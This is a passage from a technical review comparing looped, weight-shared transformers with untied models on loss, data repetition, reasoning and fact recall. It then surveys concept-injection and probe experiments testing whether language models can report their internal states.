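| 768 | +0.006 | +0.017 | +0.025 |
| 1,024 | +0.000 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

Much of this variation follows the number of training tokens per parameter. At about 15 tokens per parameter of the untied model, the gap is 0.018 nats at width 512 and 0.017 at width 768. At about 30, it is 0.032 and 0.025. An untied model's extra parameters help little until it has been trained on enough text. Chen and colleagues kept tokens per parameter constant as their models grew, which probably explains why their gap did not widen.

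Hegazy and colleagues saw the opposite trend. Their medium-sized looped model trailed the untied one after 9.8 billion tokens and overtook it when they doubled the training data. Their looped models have input injection, added noise, a varying number of passes and a learned gate that mixes old and new states, while the untied models are ordinary GPT-2 designs. Any of these differences could have affected the trend.

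In the model of width 1,024 with a shared cache, all core layers on all passes read the keys and values that the last core layer stored on its last pass, which reduces the number of caches from 15 to 4. Sharing the cache initially raised the loss on continuations of real documents further, from 3.1867 to 3.2518. In training, the shared entries had come from a run with separate caches, but in use the model reads entries it computed with the shared cache. Training the two kinds of entry to agree during the last 10% of training reduced the loss to 3.1953. Layers at different depths can therefore learn to read the same stored keys and values with little increase in loss, although reusing last-pass entries in Ouro without such training ruined its accuracy.

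### When the training text repeats

Sharing becomes an advantage when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten epochs on a fixed set of 100 million tokens and compared two ways of using more compute, adding parameters and running the core more often. The best number of passes through the core rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest, where looping lowered the loss by 0.11 nats. Adding passes used 2.2 times less compute to match the best result from adding parameters.

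Models that see the same text repeatedly start to memorise it, and their predictions on new text get worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that this overfitting depends on the number of stored parameters rather than the number of layer applications. They base this on experiments with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that limits overfitting. Larger models needed more weight decay, but additional passes through the layers hardly changed the best value.

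A further experiment separated the effect of sharing from that of depth. Models with a separate core for each pass were as deep as the looped ones but did no better than a model that runs its core once, so the benefit on repeated text requires shared parameters. On fresh text, sharing parameters requires slightly more compute, because additional parameters are useful there.

### Changes that accompany looping

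A looped model can also beat an untied one because of other changes to its design. Chen and colleagues' looped models normalise the residual stream and add back the prelude's output before each pass and before the coda. A standard transformer needed 1.12 to 1.25 times as much compute to match a model that has this operation but runs its core only once. Their figures imply that it would need about 1.10 to 1.26 times as much to match the model with two passes. On fresh text, this operation therefore accounts for essentially all of the looped model's gain over a standard transformer.

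*Loopback Transformer* reports the most favourable results for looping at equal depth. It compares looped models with standard transformers of 191 million, 374 million, 778 million, 1.4 billion and 3 billion parameters. At all five sizes, the looped models reached a lower loss with 40% to 75% as many parameters in the transformer layers. Both designs were trained on the same number of tokens and had the same unrolled depth. The looped models also had higher average accuracy on thirteen tasks.

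Loopback changes the residual stream too. It keeps the core's input $h_0$ apart from the update $\delta_i$ of each layer application and computes the next input as

$$h = h_0 + B\sum_i \pi_i\delta_i$$

The weights $\pi_i$ sum to one, depend on the content of the updates, and tend to be larger for recent ones. $B$ is the total weight on all updates. In an ordinary residual stream, every update has a weight of one, so the total grows with every layer application, but in Loopback it stays bounded as the number of passes increases.

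At the three smaller scales, Loopback also beat seven looped models with other residual designs, so its gains depend partly on how it combines updates. The standard transformers use ordinary residual addition, so their higher loss does not contradict Xiong and colleagues, who gave the tied and untied models the same design and found that sharing weights made performance slightly worse. Isolating the effect of sharing in Loopback would require an untied model with the same residual pathway.

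Smaller additions cause the same problem. The gates in *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* lowered the looped model's loss by 0.032 nats at width 768, which is more than the gap between the looped and untied models. In *Inside the Loop*, only the looped models have pass embeddings and start training with layers that write nothing to the residual stream.

### Between fully tied and fully untied

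The partial-tying experiment in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* uses reordering tasks and an unrolled depth of 12. Each model cycles through 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 groups of weights. With three groups, the layers run in the order A, B, C four times. The experiment includes one set of models with equal width and another with equal parameter counts. The scores below are the share of correct answers on sequences of 64 positions, twice the longest in training, averaged over three runs.

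| Task and condition | 1 group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects, equal width | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Four objects, equal parameters | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| $A_5$, equal width | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| $A_5$, equal parameters | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Every model with three or more groups failed on $A_5$ at equal parameter count. They scored 0.05, about what a model would get by solving the first two positions and guessing the rest. The paper concludes that reusing weights is necessary for learning $A_5$ under this restriction.

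That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a model with twelve groups has to be roughly 30% as wide as the fully tied one to match it in size. Width alone can determine whether a model learns such tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, fully tied models of width 128 never learned to combine even two arbitrary reorderings of five objects, while models of width 256 did so within 6,500 training steps. The failures on $A_5$ could therefore be due to narrow layers rather than the lack of sharing.

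The tied models that "learned" $A_5$ also scored only 0.10 and 0.15. Success on this task varies greatly between runs. In another experiment, 8 of 22 fully tied models learned it. Three runs per setting are too few to rank the settings precisely. The paper's text reports nine failed runs, although four settings with three runs each would make twelve. The results still show that sharing weights can be a better use of a small parameter budget than many narrow layers. Two groups did better than one on both tasks, so complete tying was not the best choice even with a small budget.

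### Reasoning and stored knowledge

Average loss can hide differences between kinds of task. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi and colleagues compared an untied 24-layer model with a 12-layer core run twice, both trained on 250 billion tokens. According to Le and colleagues, the looped model was more accurate at mathematical reasoning but predicted ordinary text less well. Chen and colleagues summarise the same work less favourably, saying the looped model was similar on reasoning and much worse on memorisation. In their work on Ouro, Zhu and colleagues found that looping improved a model's ability to manipulate knowledge but did not increase the amount it could store.

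One explanation is that the number of parameters limits how much a model can store, while repeated passes let it do more with what it has stored. In the two-hop experiments, looped models combined held-out facts and an untied model of equal depth did not, which is consistent with this explanation.

Later results only partly support it. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* finds that sharing does not reduce recall for the sets of facts it tests. Looped models with 4.89 million parameters outside the embeddings recovered about 8.9 bits on its recall measure, as did untied models of the same width with 19.6 and 39.1 million. Only an 88-layer untied model, narrowed to 4.68 million parameters and given the largest set of facts, clearly fell short, at 8.5 bits. Sharing should reduce recall only when the facts approach the limit of what the parameters can store, which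 is more likely with a large body of ordinary text.

Tied models don't always have an advantage in reasoning either. On the reordering tasks, which require many dependent steps, untied models did at least as well as fully tied ones at equal width. Xiong and colleagues measured only loss, so their experiments can't show whether a looped model with slightly worse average loss is better at reasoning.

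Sharing weights changes what a model learns, but loss and accuracy do not measure the model's access to its own internal states. In the experiment on stored facts, untied models that had been narrowed to match the looped models in size recalled almost as much in most cases. However, the looped models reached half their final recall after 23% to 65% of their depth, while the untied models took 93% to 99%, a difference that comparing final answers would miss. This earlier availability was measured with a separately fitted decoder, so a model that holds a fact in readable form halfway through its computation may still be unable to report that it does.

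## Tests of whether models can report their internal states

A model's report of its internal states can be plausible without depending on those states, so researchers insert a known state and check whether the report changes. Most of these tests used untied transformers, and their results serve as the baseline for looped ones.

### Concept injection

To inject a concept such as bread, researchers first need a vector for it. They record the residual stream at one layer while the model processes a prompt about bread, then subtract the stream recorded on neutral prompts. In a later conversation, they add a multiple of this vector to the stream. If $a_c$ and $a_0$ are the two recordings and $\alpha$ sets the strength, then

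$$v_c = a_c - a_0$$
$$h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so in some trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

The detection rate is the share of trials with an injection in which the model answers yes, and the false-positive rate is the same share for trials without an injection. A model that always answers yes would have a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate is evidence of detection only to the extent that it exceeds the false-positive rate.

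Identification means naming the injected concept. It does not by itself show that a model detected anything unusual, because injecting a vector for bread also makes the model more likely to output the word "bread".

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must stay inside the model, so that the model can't infer its state from what it has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely express the state. If researchers inject a vector for love into a model, it may say "I am thinking about love" only because the vector makes the word "love" more likely. A yes-or-no question about unexpected thoughts tests the fourth condition indirectly, since the vector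 doesn't obviously make "yes" more likely.

### Self-report in untied models

Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models. The two best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the layer and strength were right. The most effective layer was about two-thirds of the way up. The models claimed to notice something before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept to them.

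In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the irrelevant word "bread" as Opus 4.1's answer to a question. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector before that word, the model accepted the answer as intended. Its judgement therefore depended on its earlier states as well as on the text.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main test with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, with no false positives in 30 and 50 control trials, respectively. These rates exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause. Correct identification of the concept did not exceed 14% at any layer.

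A stricter version of the test removes the injection before the question. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed a first exchange whose text they had fixed in advance. They asked the question afterwards, so the injection could influence the answer only through the keys and values cached for the first exchange.

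A model can hold evidence of an injection that its answers do not reveal. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a transformer could read its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal that emerged around layer 48 and peaked around layer 60 before the last two or three layers weakened it.

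The injection moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with obvious answers, so it didn't simply make the model agree with everything. But it raised that probability by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Some of the main effect may therefore come from uncertainty. The document's effect varied between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

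### How Gemma3-27B detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B, an untied model with 62 layers. They then traced the path from an injection to the model's report of it. The model detected about 39% of the injections and gave no false positives.

An analysis of the MLPs used transcoders, separately trained approximations that break an MLP's output into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable property. It found two groups of features that affect the model's answer. "Evidence carriers", most common just after the injection layer, become more active as the disturbance grows in a particular direction. "Gates", in layers 45 to 61, are active by default and push the answer towards "no". The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer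 "yes".

Interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues set the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

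Naming the injected concept relied largely on different mechanisms from detecting it. To measure naming separately, Macar and colleagues began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought. Detection worked best when the concept was injected in the middle layers, while naming with this prefilled opening improved for injections closer to the top. A concept injected near the top can still influence the next word, but few layers remain to detect the change. The order of the layers also limits untied models that retrieve one fact too late to use it to look up another.

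Detection also depends on post-training. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from every stage of training, did not distinguish the two kinds of trial after supervised training on example answers. It first did so after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

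A model's tendency to refuse requests can also keep it from reporting an injection it has detected. In Gemma3-27B, Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests and used a weaker injection. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low score may therefore reflect how a model has learned to talk about itself as much as what its layers can detect.

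None of these models repeats a layer, so a model can report its internal states to some extent with just an ordinary residual stream and the key-value cache, if enough layers follow the disturbance.

### Noticing an anomaly

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may be reporting only that something is unusual. In the standard test, "my activations were changed" and "my current state is odd" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations.

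Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the standard test, but they often labelled these new trials as injections. Both models still failed when the options were an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

Singh and colleagues also argue that passing such a test would not prove that a model can report its internal states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the state vector exceeded a certain length would detect many injections without representing anything about the model's own states. They think researchers need evidence about the mechanism as well as the answers.

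When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance without reliable access to its content, then fills in a common, concrete word. They still consider this a form of introspection, like that described in accounts of people who notice something about their own thinking and invent the details.

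In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues responded in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* with a task that a model could not solve just by detecting that something was unusual. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to give that token's label or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own text as evidence.

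| Model | Correct position, with an injection | Answered "none", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy fell below that level, so the models were not responding to size alone. Accuracy was also low when the researchers put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting its vector. The averages cover six ways of labelling the tokens, and results differed widely between them. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama reported a position in 87% of the trials that had no injection. Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that gave the highest accuracy in earlier trials.

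They found that a set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change, and that one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. In one experiment, they copied the middle-layer heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one token and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the token from the later heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the token from the middle-layer heads' run in 3% to 5%. Macar and colleagues had found little role for individual attention heads, but this task requires the model to bring information from one of ten earlier tokens to the position of the answer.

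Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspective if the report depends on the internal change, does not depend on the model's own text, and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. The result shows that a report can contain more than the fact that something has changed. It doesn't meet the stricter standard of Singh and colleagues, who note that a model could report the source of a disturbance without representing its own states. Even under the broader definition, locating an injected vector is different from describing a computation, such as how the model added 36 and 59.

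### Concept injection in Ouro

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, applied concept injection to looped transformers. They expected repeated processing to help a model monitor its own states, and tested this by running the 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter versions of Ouro with one to eight passes.

They made a vector for each of 50 concepts by subtracting the average state for 100 other concepts from the state for that concept, using the layer 80% of the way through the stack. They recorded and injected vectors on each pass, so a vector from the second pass, for example, could go into the second, third or fourth. They ran 64 trials per concept. Another language model, Qwen3-235B, judged whether the answers claimed detection and named the right concept. The detection score was the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

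Detection improved overall with more passes, but the models detected injections closer to the last pass more often. Identification improved only for injections on the last pass, and running the shared layers again did not make earlier injections easier to identify.

The argument about shared detectors would predict the opposite. An injection late in the second of four passes leaves two complete passes, in which every shared layer runs again. An injection at the same layer on the fourth pass leaves only about five layers in the smaller model and ten in the larger. In an untied model, a late injection is easy to identify but hard to detect. The good identification on Ouro's last pass may likewise occur because the injection steers the output directly, which would need no access to an internal state.

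### Why early injections may go unnoticed

Later passes may overwrite the injected concept. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* provides direct evidence of this in Ouro 2.6B. The study used questions whose answers depend on an unstated concept, replaced that concept in the hidden states, and checked whether the answer changed to match.

| Passes with the replacement | Answers that changed to match |
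|---|---|
| Second only | 21% |
| Third only | 29% |
| Fourth only | 25% |
| Second, third and fourth | 38% |

In failed trials with a replacement on the second pass, the new answer had a median rank of 7 among all tokens at the end of that pass. By the end of the fourth pass, its median rank had fallen to 44 and the original answer ranked first again. The later passes had apparently recomputed the original concept from the question. No later pass could undo a replacement on the fourth pass, but it failed because the original answer was already firmly established.

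Overwriting need not prevent detection, because a layer could detect the mismatch before other layers removed it and store a trace that lasted until the answer. Small looped models that repair corrupted states also lose the evidence of interference unless some layer records it. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that Ouro rarely, if ever, keeps such a record in a form that reaches its answers.

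A less convincing explanation is that vectors represent different things on different passes. The experiment also injected vectors on the pass that had produced them, and other measurements suggest that Ouro's states have similar formats at the same layer on different passes. The conversion to output tokens at the end of each pass could still remove the unusual part of an injected state and keep the concept, or remove the concept and keep the unusual part.

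The number of passes may have affected some of the results. Ouro's final training used four passes, so runs with five to eight test the model outside its usual range. Going outside that range cannot explain a failure to recognise early injections in runs with two, three or four passes.

Model size may also matter, since the clearest free-form reports come from much larger models. The untied Qwen3-4B could still locate injections in the task with ten tokens, but that task is easier than describing an injected thought because it gives the model a short list of answers and uses selected concepts.

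Post-training is another possible cause. The reasoning version of Ouro 2.6B received supervised fine-tuning. After that stage of its own training, OLMo-3.1-32B still could not distinguish injections from controls. Ouro might contain evidence of early injections that it has not learned to report. Applying the logit lens to "yes" and "no" after every layer, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, would help test this.

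Chen and colleagues did not test an untied model in the injection experiment. An untied transformer with 96 layers might also miss an injection at layer 43 and recognise one at layer 91, so the result can't show that weight sharing makes self-monitoring worse. It does count against the hope that looping automatically brings continuous self-monitoring. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the Ouro models.

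### A newer test with three architectures

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used two tests to compare reports of internal states in two looped models and one untied model. The first test replaced a concept the model was about to name with another and checked whether the new concept appeared among the top five predictions. The second injected a concept unrelated to the model's current computation and checked whether the model ranked that concept first when asked about it.

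| Model | Replaced concept in top five | New concept ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | 80% | 31% |
| Huginn-0125 | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (untied) | 69% | 0% |

The interventions in Ouro covered passes two to four. That may be why Ouro could report new concepts here, whereas Chen and colleagues saw little recognition of an injection on one early pass.

Huginn-0125 reported replaced concepts almost perfectly, but none of 97 new concepts ranked among the top 100 tokens. The model's state depends heavily on the input, which it receives again on every pass. Replacing this input with that of another prompt, even as late as the twelfth of sixteen passes, always changed the final answer to fit the new prompt. A concept that appears only in the state competes with this repeated input.

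The study suggests that Ouro can report new concepts because its training applied the output head after every pass. Three models are too few to establish this, since they also differ in size, training data and design. The untied model's failure is surprising given the successful injections in Claude, Gemma and other untied models. The failure may depend on the type of vector, the prompt or the injected layers. The test measured the rank of the concept and did not require the model to report whether it had detected an injection, so it has no false-positive rate.

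### What models say and what probes can read

A model can also fail to report information that a probe finds in its states. Chen and colleagues measured this gap by having Ouro judge whether an answer was safe and, in a second task, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. They compared Ouro's written judgements with linear probes trained on 16,000 examples per task, again using the layer at 80% depth.

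Written judgements generally became more accurate as the number of passes rose from one to eight, while the probes slowly became less accurate. Both changes narrowed the gap. Chen and colleagues interpret the probes' decline as a possible loss of information in the hidden states.

They also argue that, in principle, the best probe must be at least as accurate as the best written judgement. The model computes its judgement from its final state, so a probe that could apply any function to that state could copy the computation. This argument doesn't cover a linear probe at one fixed layer. Its accuracy can fall because later passes arrange the information so that no single linear boundary separates it well, even if the information is still there.

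*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found the opposite trend over Ouro's usual four passes. It used linear probes to rank finished answers by quality from the internal states of a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro with additional training. At layer 8, the probes picked a best answer in 40% of cases on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, where chance was 28%. At layers 16 and 24, probes trained on the fourth pass worked about as well on first-pass states as probes trained on the first pass. The direction that separates good answers from bad ones therefore seems to be largely the same across passes, with a weaker signal on the first.

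The two studies used different tasks and layers, so both trends may be real. But Kirin's result rules out the general claim that repeated passes make information about answers harder to read. Similar probes worked on a standard 40-layer transformer, so such information can be readable without looping.

Neither experiment shows that Ouro uses the information the probes find. In the mathematics task, Ouro judged solutions that another model, Qwen3-235B, had written, so the task tests how well Ouro checks a text rather than whether it can identify how it reached its own answers.

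Kirin came closer to studying a model's own processing. It applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems, before the model had stated an answer. When the probe rated a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem, it rated the correct one higher in 74% of pairs. But a separate language model given only the text did about as well, and attempts to use the signal to improve the original model's answers failed.

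### Reports on attention and MLP activations

No study appears to have tested whether a model can report which tokens its attention heads drew on, or how active its MLP units were, by checking its answers against the recorded values. The closest work is about what a model's features generally do. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe which inputs activate an internal feature and to predict the outcome of activation patching. Models explained their own computations better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable.

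This suggests that a model has some advantage in interpreting its own features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this idea the privileged access hypothesis and cites evidence against it. For example, models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'. Describing a feature's usual role is also different from reporting how strongly it responded a moment ago.

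In another experiment, Ji-An and colleagues asked models to predict labels computed from the models' own activations. Each model saw labeled example sentences and then had to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well using only the token embeddings, before any layer had run. They also created labels from an arbitrary direction in the model's states, which had no clear connection to the meaning of the sentences. The models then did little better than always choosing the more common label. A valid test of whether models can report their activations has to rule out the possibility that they are predicting the labels from the input text alone.

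Different attention patterns can give the same head output, so a fair test would first measure how much information about a pattern reaches the residual stream, and then measure how much of that information the model can report.

### A matched test of weight sharing

To find out whether repetition improves self-report, researchers would need to run the same injection experiment in tied and untied models with equal unrolled depth and training. For example, one model could run a 12-layer core four times, and the other could have 48 separate layers of the same width. Both would be trained on the same text in the same order. A narrower untied model with the same number of parameters as the looped one would be a useful third case.

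The training objective has to match as well. If the looped model's output head is trained on the state after every pass, the untied model's head should be trained on the states after layers 12, 24, 36 and 48. Otherwise researchers could mistake an effect of the extra predictions for an effect of weight sharing. Both models would also need the same post-training, including preference optimisation, and each would need several training runs from different starting points.

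Researchers would then inject each concept at the same point in the unrolled network, such as the 22nd layer application, which is layer 10 of the looped model's second pass. They would record the concept's vector at that point separately in each model, since the two may use different formats. Zou and colleagues scale an injection to the length of the state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,v_c$$

Here $v_c$ has length one, so the disturbance is equal in relative size, but its effect on later layers may still differ and needs to be measured separately. Injecting only at tokens before the question would limit direct steering of the answer. The controls would include random vectors, manipulated prompts, unrelated yes-or-no questions and trials without an injection.

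If the layers that detect disturbances sit in the middle of the core, the looped model should have its clearest advantage for injections late in any pass but the last. An injection just after those layers on the second pass should still trigger them on the third, provided the disturbance survives that long. The untied model would detect it only if separate detectors had formed higher up.

A second experiment could test whether one learned detector works on every pass. Researchers would fine-tune both models to report concepts injected in the first 12 layer applications until they did so equally well, then inject concepts in the other 36. Fine-tuning the looped model changes the layers that run on all four passes, whereas the untied model may learn the task only in some of its layers. If the looped model recognised the later injections more often, with no more false positives, weight sharing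 would have helped a skill learned at one depth transfer to others.
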